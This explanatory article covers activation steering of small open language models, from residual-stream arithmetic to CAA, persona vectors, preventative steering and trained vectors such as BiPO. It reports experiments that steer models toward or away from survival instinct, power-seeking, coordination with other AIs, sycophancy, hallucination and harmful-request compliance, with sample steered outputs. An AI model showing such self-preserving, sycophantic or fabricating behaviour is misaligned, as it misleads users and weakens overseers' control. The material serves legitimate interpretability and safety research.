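# Steering small language models by editing their internal features, and what it shows about controlling larger ones

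## What is inside a language model that can be edited?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing numbers inside it while it runs. A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. To choose the next word, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Some patterns in these numbers tend to appear with things a person would recognise, such as a topic, an angry tone or a tendency to refuse requests. When a researcher adds or removes one of these patterns, the model's output often changes to match.

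People more often control a model by prompting, which changes the text it receives, or by fine-tuning, which uses further training to change its parameters, or weights. These are the numbers that training sets and that stay fixed afterwards. Steering edits the model's activations, which are different for every text, and leaves the prompt and weights unchanged. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 130 papers on steering and closely related methods. It describes the common procedure as two steps: find out how the model represents a concept, then use that to change the model's behaviour. Most of this work uses small models, of up to about 30 billion parameters, whose weights anyone can download and inspect.

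### From a sentence to the next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with 8 billion parameters, is a typical small one. Arora, Wu and colleagues tested its grammar in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), using unfinished sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like". The next word should be a singular verb, "does", because the subject is "athlete", even though the nearer noun, "managers", is plural.

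A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table, the embedding, then maps each token to a list of 4,096 numbers. This list is the starting state of that token's residual stream, a running total that every later part of the model reads from and adds to.

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each layer makes two additions. The first comes from attention, the only part of the model that moves information between tokens. For each token, attention computes a set of weights over that token and the ones before it, and adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions. This is how the fact that "athlete" is singular can reach the position of "like", four words further on. The second addition comes from the layer's neurons, 14,336 of them. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes it through a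 nonlinear function. The result decides how much of the neuron's own fixed output vector goes back into the stream. Leaving out some rescaling, the whole of a layer is

new stream = old stream + attention output + neuron output.

After the last layer, the model compares the final activation at "like" with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary. Each comparison gives a score, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. Arora and colleagues measured grammar by subtracting the score for the wrong verb form from the score for the right one.

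Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total, so a steering program can add a vector to that total too. If it does so halfway through the model, all the later layers receive the vector exactly as they would the output of another component. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this additive structure also lets researchers split a model's final prediction into contributions from separate parts.

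### Activations as vectors

An activation of 4,096 numbers is a vector, an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The arithmetic is the same in two dimensions, which is easier to picture. The length of the vector (3, 4) is the square root of 3² + 4², which is 5. The dot product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds the results, so (3, 4) · (4, 3) = 12 + 12 = 24. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by both lengths, and it depends only on the angle between the arrows.

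| Compared with a = (3, 4) | Length | Dot product with a | Cosine similarity | Relation to a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 8) | 10 | 50 | 1 | same direction, twice as long |
| (4, 3) | 5 | 24 | 0.96 | nearly the same direction |
| (−4, 3) | 5 | 0 | 0 | perpendicular |
| (−3, −4) | 5 | −25 | −1 | opposite |

A vector's direction is determined by the proportions among its numbers, regardless of its length, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have the same direction. The dot product of an activation with a vector of length 1 measures how far the activation extends in that vector's direction. Neurons and the final scoring step also use dot products to read the residual stream.

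In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, whereas two random arrows drawn on a sheet of paper often point roughly the same way. The cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions is typically about 0.016 in size.

### Two hypotheses about directions

Nothing so far implies that a direction in this space should mean anything. The linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that directions do, and that models represent features (properties of the text or task, such as "plural" or "written in French") in this form. It has two parts, which Chris Olah named in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). "Composition as Addition" means that when several features are present, the activation is the sum of their vectors. "Intensity as Scaling" means that a feature which is more strongly present keeps its direction and gets a longer vector. If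 features 1, 2 and so on have directions W₁, W₂, … and strengths x₁, x₂, …, the activation is

x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

Steering by addition means adding αW₁, where α is a number the researcher chooses. This raises the strength of feature 1 from x₁ to x₁ + α and does not change the other terms.

The strength of a feature, meaning the length of its vector, can represent different things. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a longer vector may well represent more of a graded property such as loudness. For a person or an object, which is either present or absent, length is closer to a measure of how strongly the text indicates its presence or how salient the text makes it.

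The popular form of the hypothesis comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022). They expected it to hold because most of the arithmetic in a neural network is linear, and because a neuron can pick out a linearly stored feature in one step, while features stored in other ways would take several layers to unpack. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers took the hypothesis as a working assumption without testing it.

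The idea that models represent features as directions remains a hypothesis, and according to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), the field has no consensus on how to formulate it. The strong version says that all features are directions, but researchers have published counterexamples, such as days of the week, which lie on a circle. The weak version says that only some features are, which is almost impossible to refute because anyone can reply that a counterexample is not one of those features. Lee and colleagues propose making the claim only about one feature at a time, in a specified model, layer and body of text. This narrower claim is enough for steering experiments, because each one pushes on particular directions in a particular model.

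The second hypothesis, superposition, is that a network stores more features than it has dimensions or neurons by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular. A space of 4,096 dimensions holds at most 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues use superposition to explain how a model of general text could keep track of far more features than it has dimensions, as it plausibly must. They also use it to explain why many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, as researchers had already found.

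"Toy Models of Superposition" shows that a network can store more features than it has dimensions. It describes very small networks trained to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

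The drawback of the pentagon is that its features interfere with each other. Neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31, and the others are 144 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.81. When one feature is present at strength 1, a dot product therefore also finds 0.31 of each neighbour. A nonlinear step can filter out such small false readings as long as few features are present at once, so superposition helps only when features are rare. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) shows mathematically that a single layer can store exponentially more sparse features than it has neurons, in a form that the next layer can easily read. This does not establish that trained models use that capacity, and Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear what carries over from their toy networks to real ones.

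*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, challenges the case for superposition in real models. Cammarata argues that the early examples of polysemantic neurons had more ordinary causes, and that a neuron's seemingly unrelated jobs mostly develop from one another. One neuron, for example, went from detecting "iy" to "diy" and then to "do it yourself". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, roughly 90% of the cases had one main job, though Cammarata notes that the figure depends on what counts as one job.

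*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a more systematic companion study, examined a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron outputs on each run increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Short written descriptions of neurons were enough to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, though this only required telling passages that activate the neuron from random text, which is fairly easy. The study still found some polysemantic neurons. Similarly, in Arora and colleagues' grammar test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 of the roughly 459,000 neurons accounted for nearly all of the preference for the right verb.

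This dispute matters less for steering, because it is about neurons and most steering edits the residual stream. The architecture gives no special role to any single one of the 4,096 numbers there, so features would be directions that combine many of them in any case, and those directions could still overlap. If they do, a push along one direction also moves the readings of its neighbours, by 31% as much in the pentagon, and this is one way that steering could change behaviour it was not meant to touch. The worry about overlap also led researchers to sparse autoencoders, small networks that try to separate the directions.

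### Reading and intervening

Researchers can read a property from an activation or change the activation. To read a property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular, they train a simple classifier called a probe to predict it from the activation. Changing the activation and observing what the model does next is called an intervention.

Probes can be very accurate if they are trained to detect the right property. Lee and colleagues describe work on a small transformer that others had trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player to move or to the opponent reached 99%.

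High probe accuracy can also mislead. A probe is itself a trained model, and what it learns may have little to do with the model under study. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites an experiment in which probes scored 97.5% on a real linguistic task and 91.9% on a control task. Control tasks usually assign labels to words at random. A model may also encode a property without using it. *Before the Choice* (2026) reports that Ravichander and colleagues showed in 2021 that probes can succeed on properties the model does not need for its task. Because a probe does not change the model, its accuracy would be the same whether or not any later layer used the information.

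An intervention tests this. The researcher picks an output, such as the score for "does" minus the score for "do", runs the model once normally and once with the edit, and takes the difference between the two results. One common edit is ablation, which removes a direction or switches off a component. Elazar and colleagues used it in 2021 to test which grammatical properties a model relied on. They removed, one after another, the directions a probe could use to detect a property, then measured how much worse the model did. As a control, they removed an equal number of random directions, since any damage to an activation may hurt performance somewhat.

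*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a similar experiment on BERT, an early transformer from Google, in which researchers erased grammatical number at different layers. They found that BERT encodes grammatical number for nouns and for verbs in separate sets of directions. A probe for "plural" trained only on nouns would not have revealed this, and editing along its direction might have no effect on verbs.

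Steering is an intervention, so its effects provide causal evidence that probe accuracy does not. Many studies find a direction by reading the model's activations and then test it by steering.

### The models used

Models are trained in stages, and steering results can differ between stages. A base model has been trained only to continue text from a very large collection of documents. Fine-tuning trains a model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A chat-tuned model is a base model that its developer has fine-tuned to answer questions and follow instructions. This usually includes preference training, which uses human or automated ratings of the model's answers. Of the 229 experiments that Wehner and colleagues tallied, 164 used models without preference training, although nearly all the models that the public uses have had it.

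Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to some of them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which has about 16.8 million entries, LoRA can train a 4,096 by 8 matrix and an 8 by 4,096 matrix and add their product to the original. The two smaller matrices have 65,536 entries in total, about 0.4% as many as the original. Because LoRA takes less compute than full fine-tuning, it is the easiest form of fine-tuning for small steering studies to use as a comparison.

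Many papers use another language model as a judge of whether an edit made a text angrier or more honest. This is quick and often works, but Wehner and colleagues warn that such judges are biased and sometimes inaccurate.

Most steering research uses small open models. Steering requires access to the activations, and companies that sell the largest models generally give customers only text. Small models also run on cheaper hardware. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on one good graphics card, while a trillion-parameter model would need about 2,000 gigabytes. Finally, a downloaded model stays the same, so another group can repeat an experiment years later, whereas a company may alter or withdraw a model it hosts.

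The most commonly used model families are GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019), Pythia (from the research group EleutherAI, which released snapshots from throughout training), Llama (Meta), Gemma (Google) and Qwen (Alibaba). Wehner and colleagues reviewed the literature up to August 2024 and found that most experiments used models of 3 to 10 billion parameters and that eight of the ten most popular models were Llamas or derived from them. Only one group had steered a proprietary model that ranked among the most capable at the time. The choice has since widened, and Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability tools, lists sparse autoencoders for recent Gemma and Qwen models, for Olmo 3 and for OpenAI's open gpt-oss models.

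### Before 2023

The idea of editing meaning by arithmetic is older than the transformer. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that in the word vectors of an early neural language model, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" came out close to "queen", as if one direction stood for gender. Such sums are less reliable than this example suggests. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a later set of word vectors, solved 75% of one collection of analogies but under 30% of a larger one. In 2017 Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found a single neuron that tracked whether a review was favourable. When they fixed its value high or low, the network wrote praise or complaints. Subramani, Suresh and Peters came closest to present practice in 2022. For each sentence they chose, they ran a separate optimisation to find a vector that, when added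 to the activations of a small GPT-2 model, made it produce that sentence almost word for word with its weights unchanged. They could also shift the sentiment of a sentence by adding the difference between the vectors for positive and negative sentences.

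## How is a steering vector computed from contrasting examples?

Researchers compute most steering vectors by running a model on text that shows some property and on similar text that does not, then taking the difference between the recorded activations. In 2022, Subramani and colleagues needed a separate optimisation for every vector. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, got a working vector by running a model on two one-word prompts. Researchers still use the methods of 2023, but that year's models are long out of date and their scores are mainly of historical interest.

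### Two prompts and a subtraction

Turner and colleagues called their method activation addition. *Activation Engineering*, an index of posts on the online forum LessWrong, dates the first description to 13 May 2023. The researchers used GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and a residual stream of 1,600 numbers.

To make a model's text more loving, researchers ran the model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate" and recorded the residual stream just before one chosen layer. They subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, token by token, and multiplied the difference by a steering strength. Then they gave the model an ordinary prompt and, at the same layer, added the scaled difference to the residual streams of the first few tokens. The rest of the run continued as usual, and the change could affect later tokens through attention.

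Given the prompt "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With the vector, it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Turner and colleagues picked the most compelling of three completions for each example like this, so the examples do not show how often the method works.

Their wedding vector is the model's activations on the prompt "weddings" minus its activations on a single space. Without the vector, about 2% of the model's continuations contained words related to weddings. Adding it at layer 6 of 48 raised that to more than 90%.

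Turner and colleagues tested whether the vector simply acts like an extra word in the prompt by measuring how well the model predicted sentences from web pages. The vector reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 12.5% on sentences from pages about weddings and by 0.6% on other sentences. Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence reduced perplexity by 11% on the wedding pages but raised it by 13% on the others.

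Some vectors failed. Subtracting the activation for a space from the activation for "Love" gave a vector that had no effect, and the model went on insulting people. The activation for "Love" presumably includes much that is unrelated to love, such as being a lone capitalised word at the start of a text. Subtracting "Hate" removes more of this than subtracting a space does, and leaves something closer to the intended contrast. Subtracting a space can still work, as it did for the wedding vector. Too much strength also caused problems, and at a strength of 100 a wedding vector made the model write broken sentences.

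A later version of the paper added tests on Llama 3 8B. The model turned negative film reviews positive 67% of the time with a "Love" minus "Hate" vector and 42% of the time without one. The perplexity of its text rose from 6.1 to 15.2, a sign of less fluent writing.

### The difference of means

A vector from one pair of prompts can carry accidents of the words chosen. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs to reduce this noise. (Other papers often cite the work under the name Rimsky.) They tested contrastive activation addition, or CAA, on the chat-tuned Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The procedure has five steps:

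1. Take a multiple-choice question with two answers, one of which shows the behaviour. For corrigibility, meaning acceptance of human correction, one question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Answer (A) consents and answer (B) does not.
2. Make two copies of the question. End one with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, and the other with the remaining letter.
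3. Run the model on both copies and record the residual stream at the answer letter, at one layer. By then attention can have brought in the content of the answer that the letter stands for.
4. Subtract the second activation from the first, and average these differences over all the questions.
5. While the model writes, multiply the average by the steering strength and add it, at one layer, to every token after the user's prompt.

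Step 4 is easiest to follow with activations of only three numbers.

| | Shows the behaviour | Does not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (2, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Pair 2 | (4, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | (3, 0, 0) |
| Average | (3, 0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0.5, 0.5) | (2, 0, 0) |

The second and third numbers stand for whatever the two prompts in a pair have in common, such as the subject of the question. They vary between pairs but not within a pair, so they cancel. The average of the differences equals the difference between the two column averages, hence the name "difference of means". Adding the vector at strength 2 to a new activation, say (1, 2, 1), gives

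(1, 2, 1) + 2 × (2, 0, 0) = (5, 2, 1).

Only the first number changes.

Averaging does not remove anything that always accompanies the behaviour. Suppose the answers showing the behaviour are also always longer, and a longer answer adds 1 to the second number. The left-hand activations become (2, 2, 0) and (4, 1, 1), the differences become (1, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 0), and the vector becomes (2, 1, 0). Adding this vector at strength 2 changes (1, 2, 1) to (5, 4, 1), which also pushes the model towards longer answers. More pairs with the same flaw would not fix this, but balancing the pairs would. If the longer answer shows the behaviour in pair 1 and lacks it in pair 2, the differences are (1, 1, 0) and (3, −1, 0), and the average is (2, 0, 0) again.

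The answer letters in CAA are a confound of this kind. Panickssery and colleagues found that the activations grouped by answer letter, "A" or "B", for every behaviour. If the answer showing the behaviour were always labelled "A", the vector would partly represent choosing "A". Using each letter equally often for that answer cancels this effect. About a third of the way through the layers, the activations began to separate by behaviour too. For refusal in the 7-billion-parameter model, this happened abruptly at layer 10.

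Panickssery and colleagues tried steering at every layer and found the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. They rescaled the vectors for all seven behaviours to the same length. The scores below come from steering at layer 13 with strengths of −1, 0 and +1. For the larger model, they are the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, on 50 questions not used to build the vector. For the smaller model, they are GPT-4's ratings of free-form answers. The stated scale was 1 to 10, but several averages are below 1, so GPT-4 evidently gave zeros too.

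| Behaviour | 13B, multiple choice (−1 / 0 / +1) | 7B, free-form answers (−1 / 0 / +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 / 0.22 / 0.39 | 0.58 / 0.26 / 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 / 0.57 / 0.83 | 2.30 / 2.82 / 4.70 |
| Hallucination (inventing facts) | 0.42 / 0.54 / 0.78 | 2.60 / 3.28 / 3.84 |
| Myopic reward (taking less, sooner) | 0.44 / 0.49 / 0.66 | 0.20 / 1.65 / 4.38 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 / 0.35 / 0.63 | 4.28 / 4.75 / 5.66 |
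| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | 0.56 / 0.63 / 0.60 | 0.26 / 0.58 / 1.26 |
| Refusal | 0.56 / 0.78 / 0.86 | 4.60 / 4.62 / 4.62 |

Most of the vectors worked in both directions. Adding the survival-instinct vector raised the probability of a matching answer from 0.35 to 0.63, and subtracting it lowered it to 0.28. Panickssery and colleagues wrote that steering moved all seven behaviours as intended in free-form answers, which slightly overstates the results. The refusal vector barely changed the smaller model's free-form answers, and subtracting the AI-coordination vector raised the score it should have lowered. In the larger model, adding the sycophancy vector made sycophantic choices slightly less likely.

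The sycophancy vector had a clearer effect on the smaller model's free-form answers, even though it was computed from multiple-choice questions. At strength 2, that model told a user that eating only dessert was a great idea, and at −2 it declined to recommend the diet. Vectors computed from the base version of Llama 2 7B also steered the chat-tuned version, most strongly between layers 10 and 15. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) extends the refusal experiment to the 70-billion-parameter model.

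### Probes and principal components

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) edited individual attention heads to make LLaMA 7B more truthful. Each layer has several heads, which separately gather information from other tokens and add their results to the residual stream. Li and colleagues used questions and answers from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, to train a probe for every head to tell true answers from false ones. Many of these probes did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy.

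They kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. The steering vector for each of these heads was its average activation on true answers minus its average activation on false answers. Whenever the model produced a token, they shifted the head's output in that direction by a fixed multiple of the activations' usual spread along it.

Li and colleagues also tested the direction a probe learns, which is the one that best separates the two groups. Their main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model gains nothing by always replying "I have no comment". LLaMA 7B scored 30.5% without steering, 34.8% with the probes' directions and 42.3% with the difference of means. Random directions gave 31.2%, so disturbing the heads was not enough to produce the gain.

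| Model | Truthful answers | Truthful × informative |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 32.7% | 32.5% |
| Alpaca, steered | 66.6% | 65.1% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% | 51.5% |
| Vicuna, steered | 88.6% | 74.0% |

Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA that other groups fine-tuned to follow instructions. Vicuna became much more truthful, but its share of informative answers (the second score divided by the first) fell from about 93% to 84%. The same vectors improved LLaMA 7B less on questions from other sources, raising its score from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions (real Google queries) and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA.

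Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, replaced the average with a principal component, the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. For honesty, they gave a model the same statements under an instruction to be honest and an instruction to be dishonest, and took the difference between the activations at each token. They then reversed the sign of every other difference before calculating the component. The calculation usually starts by subtracting the average, which would remove what the differences share if no signs were reversed. In the toy example, the differences (1, 0, 0) and (3, 0, 0) become (1, 0, 0) and (−3, 0, 0), which vary only along the first number, so the method finds the same direction as before. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so someone still has to check which way along it means "honest".

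On multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions, adding this fixed vector raised the accuracy of Llama 2 Chat from 31.0% to 34.1% at 7 billion parameters, and from 35.9% to 42.4% at 13 billion. Accuracy reached 47.9% and 54.0%, respectively, when Zou and colleagues computed a new difference for each question by running it under both instructions, which took more than three times the computation. The gap suggests that using one vector for all inputs misses much of the instructions' effect.

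They also used descriptions of more and less pleasant situations to compare ways of finding a direction in the 13-billion-parameter model. A logistic regression probe was the most accurate classifier, but adding or subtracting its direction hardly changed what the model wrote. The difference of means did best overall across classification, steering and removal. Li and colleagues had found the same ordering for truthfulness, which is another sign that a model may make little use of the direction a probe finds.

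Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, point out that activation addition, CAA, inference-time intervention and the fixed vectors of Zou and colleagues all steer by adding a multiple of one vector. The methods differ in where they add the vector and how they compute it, and some later ones train it. Contrasting prompts are still the "standard recipe", according to *AutoLexSteer* (2026), but the recipe needs two things to contrast. A model can refuse or answer a request, but the word "bank" has no natural opposite. *AutoLexSteer* therefore uses lists of clues that suggest a word without naming it, one list for the word to encourage and one for the word to avoid.

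### Persona vectors

CAA needs a set of suitable multiple-choice questions for every behaviour. In 2025 Chen, Arditi and colleagues, working in a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, automated this part. Their pipeline starts from the name of a character trait and a short description, and produces what they called a persona vector. Later groups have reused it widely, and Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, and *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describe the steps:

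1. A capable language model writes pairs of opposing system prompts (standing instructions that come before a conversation), usually five. One prompt in each pair demands the trait and the other forbids it. The same model writes questions likely to bring the trait out and a guide for scoring answers.
2. The model under study answers the questions under each prompt.
3. A judge model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, and the pipeline drops answers that did not do what the prompt demanded.
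4. At each layer, the pipeline averages the residual stream over all the tokens of an answer.
5. It subtracts the mean for answers without the trait from the mean for answers with it, which gives one vector per layer.

The researcher then chooses a layer and a strength by testing different options. Robertson and colleagues used five pairs of prompts and 100 questions, so they averaged 500 differences at each layer.

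This method differs from CAA mainly in taking activations from whole answers in the model's own words. Robertson and colleagues found that this gave better steering than using activations from only the last token before the answer. Averaging worked well for traits whose activation differences pointed in much the same direction for every question, but poorly when the direction varied. Using whole answers also removes the letters "A" and "B" as a confound, but it can introduce others, since a malicious answer may also differ from a kind one in length and vocabulary.

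Chen, Arditi and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, focusing on evil, sycophancy and hallucination but also trying milder traits such as humour and apathy. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) extends the pipeline to 240 traits, from "speculative" to "acerbic". *Anatomy of Post-Training* also covers 240. There, "evil" was the only trait for which too few answers passed the filter, presumably because chat-tuned models rarely comply when asked to play a villain.

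Subtracting the vectors as the model writes suppresses traits well. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) ran the unmodified pipeline on the two original models and on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Without steering, the three models scored between 4% and 34% for sycophancy and hallucination. Subtracting the vectors brought every score below 6%. Coherence ratings stayed above 89%, except for hallucination in the Llama model, where the rating fell to 40% at the highest strength. Adding a vector strengthens the trait. According to *Persona Matters* (2026), a strength of 2 near the middle layer is enough to cause measurable shifts but usually doesn't ruin the text.

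### Using the vector during training

Fine-tuning can teach a model unwanted traits along with the intended skill. Chen, Arditi and colleagues found that they could often prevent this with "preventative steering", which adds the persona vector for the unwanted trait during training and removes it afterwards. Although the vector makes the model more evil or more sycophantic during training, according to *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) it supplies a constant "dose" of the trait, so there is less pressure for training to build the trait into the weights.

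Suppose a model fits malicious training examples best when its activations extend 5 units in the "evil" direction, and it starts at 1. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights to add the missing 4 units. If the steering vector adds those 4 units during training, the weights don't need to change, and the model returns to 1 when the vector is removed. If the vector adds 6 units, training changes the weights to subtract 2, so removing the vector leaves the model at −1, less evil than it was before training.

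Grant and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on answers full of manipulation and cruelty. On their harshest data, ordinary fine-tuning brought the model's "evil" score to 91.7 out of 100, and adding the vector at one layer held it to 33.3. On milder data, the score was 34.3 without the vector and 1.3 with it. The effect depended on the choice of vector, since a random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait in place and the sycophancy vector left 95%. Preventative steering also lowered the score of models that were already evil, as expected from the arithmetic above.

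The protection also interfered with harmless learning. Grant and colleagues rewrote the malicious answers in capital letters, a harmless habit that a selective method should let the model learn. After ordinary training, 99.4% of the model's text was in capitals. With the vector at strength 2, the share fell to 50.8%. At strengths of 3 or more, the vector blocked the evil behavior almost completely, but it also blocked the capitals.

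They also found that the training signal pushed activations further in the evil direction without the vector, but pushed them back when the vector was added. This only partly supports the "dose" explanation. When Grant and colleagues removed the part of the signal along that direction, the protection weakened but did not disappear. At strengths that protected the model, the vector could also make the training text harder for the model to predict, whereas a vector that merely supplied the change training would otherwise make should have made it easier.

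Training a model to state unfamiliar facts may also make it more likely to state things it does not know. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) studied this problem by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts from after its training data ended, which raised its accuracy on those facts from about 6% to 93%. They then looked for the steering strength that returned hallucination to its original level. Subtracting the hallucination vector after training achieved this but cut accuracy on the new facts to 37%. Adding the vector during training, called preventative steering, left accuracy at 79% and did not reduce scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. They also trained on medical data that encourages no bad trait. Preventative steering still lowered sycophancy and hallucination to about zero, with a negligible effect on MMLU.

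Tang and colleagues got weaker protection from preventative steering. Their training data raised sycophancy and hallucination to between 89% and 100%. With steering at strength 3, sycophancy was still 28% to 76%, depending on the model, and hallucination was 70% to 95%. They added the vector at a single layer, while Chen and Arditi added it at every layer, which may explain some of the difference.

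The hallucination vector had a larger effect on compliance with harmful requests, which it was not meant to change. After fine-tuning on the hallucination data alone, the three models complied with 61% to 91% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test. With the vector present during training, they complied with 4% to 22%. Much of this drop may come from the vector undoing damage to refusal that the hallucination data had caused. The sycophancy vector changed the safety scores less and in inconsistent directions, and raised compliance in the Llama model from 8.2% to 11.9%. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, varied by at most 2.1 percentage points within any series of vector strengths, so they would not have revealed these changes.

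## Can a steering vector be trained instead?

A difference of means measures how a model's activations differ between two sets of texts, but not how adding the vector changes the model's output. Gradient descent, the procedure that sets a model's weights during ordinary training, can instead optimize a vector for its effect on the output. Researchers freeze every weight and train only the vector, which for Llama 3.1 8B means 4,096 numbers. In 2022, Subramani and colleagues trained vectors this way for one sentence at a time. More recent methods aim for a vector that also works on new prompts.

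### One training step

The training data are prompts paired with wanted responses, such as ordinary questions answered with a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. In the simplest objective that Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, training looks for the vector v with the smallest loss, where

loss = −Σ log p(yᵢ | prompt, earlier response tokens, αv added at one layer)

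and yᵢ is the i-th token of the wanted response. If the model gives the two tokens of a short response probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, the loss is −ln 0.1 − ln 0.5, or about 3.0. If a better vector raises the first probability to 0.2, the loss falls to 2.3. A training step goes as follows:

1. Run the model on a prompt and its wanted response, adding αv to the residual stream at the chosen layer.
2. Compute the loss from the probabilities of the response's tokens.
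3. Work backwards through the later layers to find the gradient, which gives, for each number in v, how fast the loss would change if that number rose slightly.
4. Move each number a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and leave the weights alone.

Suppose v has three numbers and starts at (0, 0, 0), the gradient is (−2, 0, 1) and the step size is 0.1. The new vector is (0.2, 0, −0.1). Training repeats this update over many examples. Averaging takes less compute because it needs only one forward run per text, but training adjusts the vector based on everything the later layers do with it.

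### Training on preferences

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, trained vectors because they had noticed a weakness in CAA. One of CAA's questions asks whether to keep a hidden hoard of gold or report it. They appended the answer letter for keeping the gold, added the wealth-seeking vector and let Llama 2 7B Chat continue, but the model wrote that it could not recommend claiming the gold. CAA computes its vector from the activation at the answer letter, and that activation evidently predicted poorly what the model would write next.

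Their method, bi-directional preference optimisation or BiPO, uses pairs of complete responses to the same question, one showing the target behaviour and one showing its opposite. Let G be the amount by which the vector raises the log probability of the target response, minus the amount by which it raises that of the opposite one. The loss is

−log σ(βG)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. A vector of zeros gives G = 0 and a loss of 0.69. If the vector raises the target's log probability by 2 and lowers the opposite's by 1, then G = 3, and with β = 0.1 the loss is 0.55. Only the gap counts, so training can also reduce the loss by making the opposite response less likely.

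Training is "bi-directional" because each step, with equal probability, either adds the vector and favours the target response or subtracts it and favours the opposite response. This trains a single vector to work in both directions.

Cao and colleagues trained vectors at layer 15 of Llama 2 7B Chat and layer 13 of Mistral 7B. On four traits, including power-seeking and survival instinct, BiPO shifted GPT-4's ratings of free-form answers over a wider range than CAA did. Llama's average power-seeking rating, on a scale of 1 to 4, was 1.2 with the vector subtracted, 1.67 without it and 2.38 with it added. With a hallucination vector added, the model agreed that NATO was a multinational rock band and made up a history for it. The four trait vectors hardly changed MMLU scores, which stayed between 45.4% and 46.0%.

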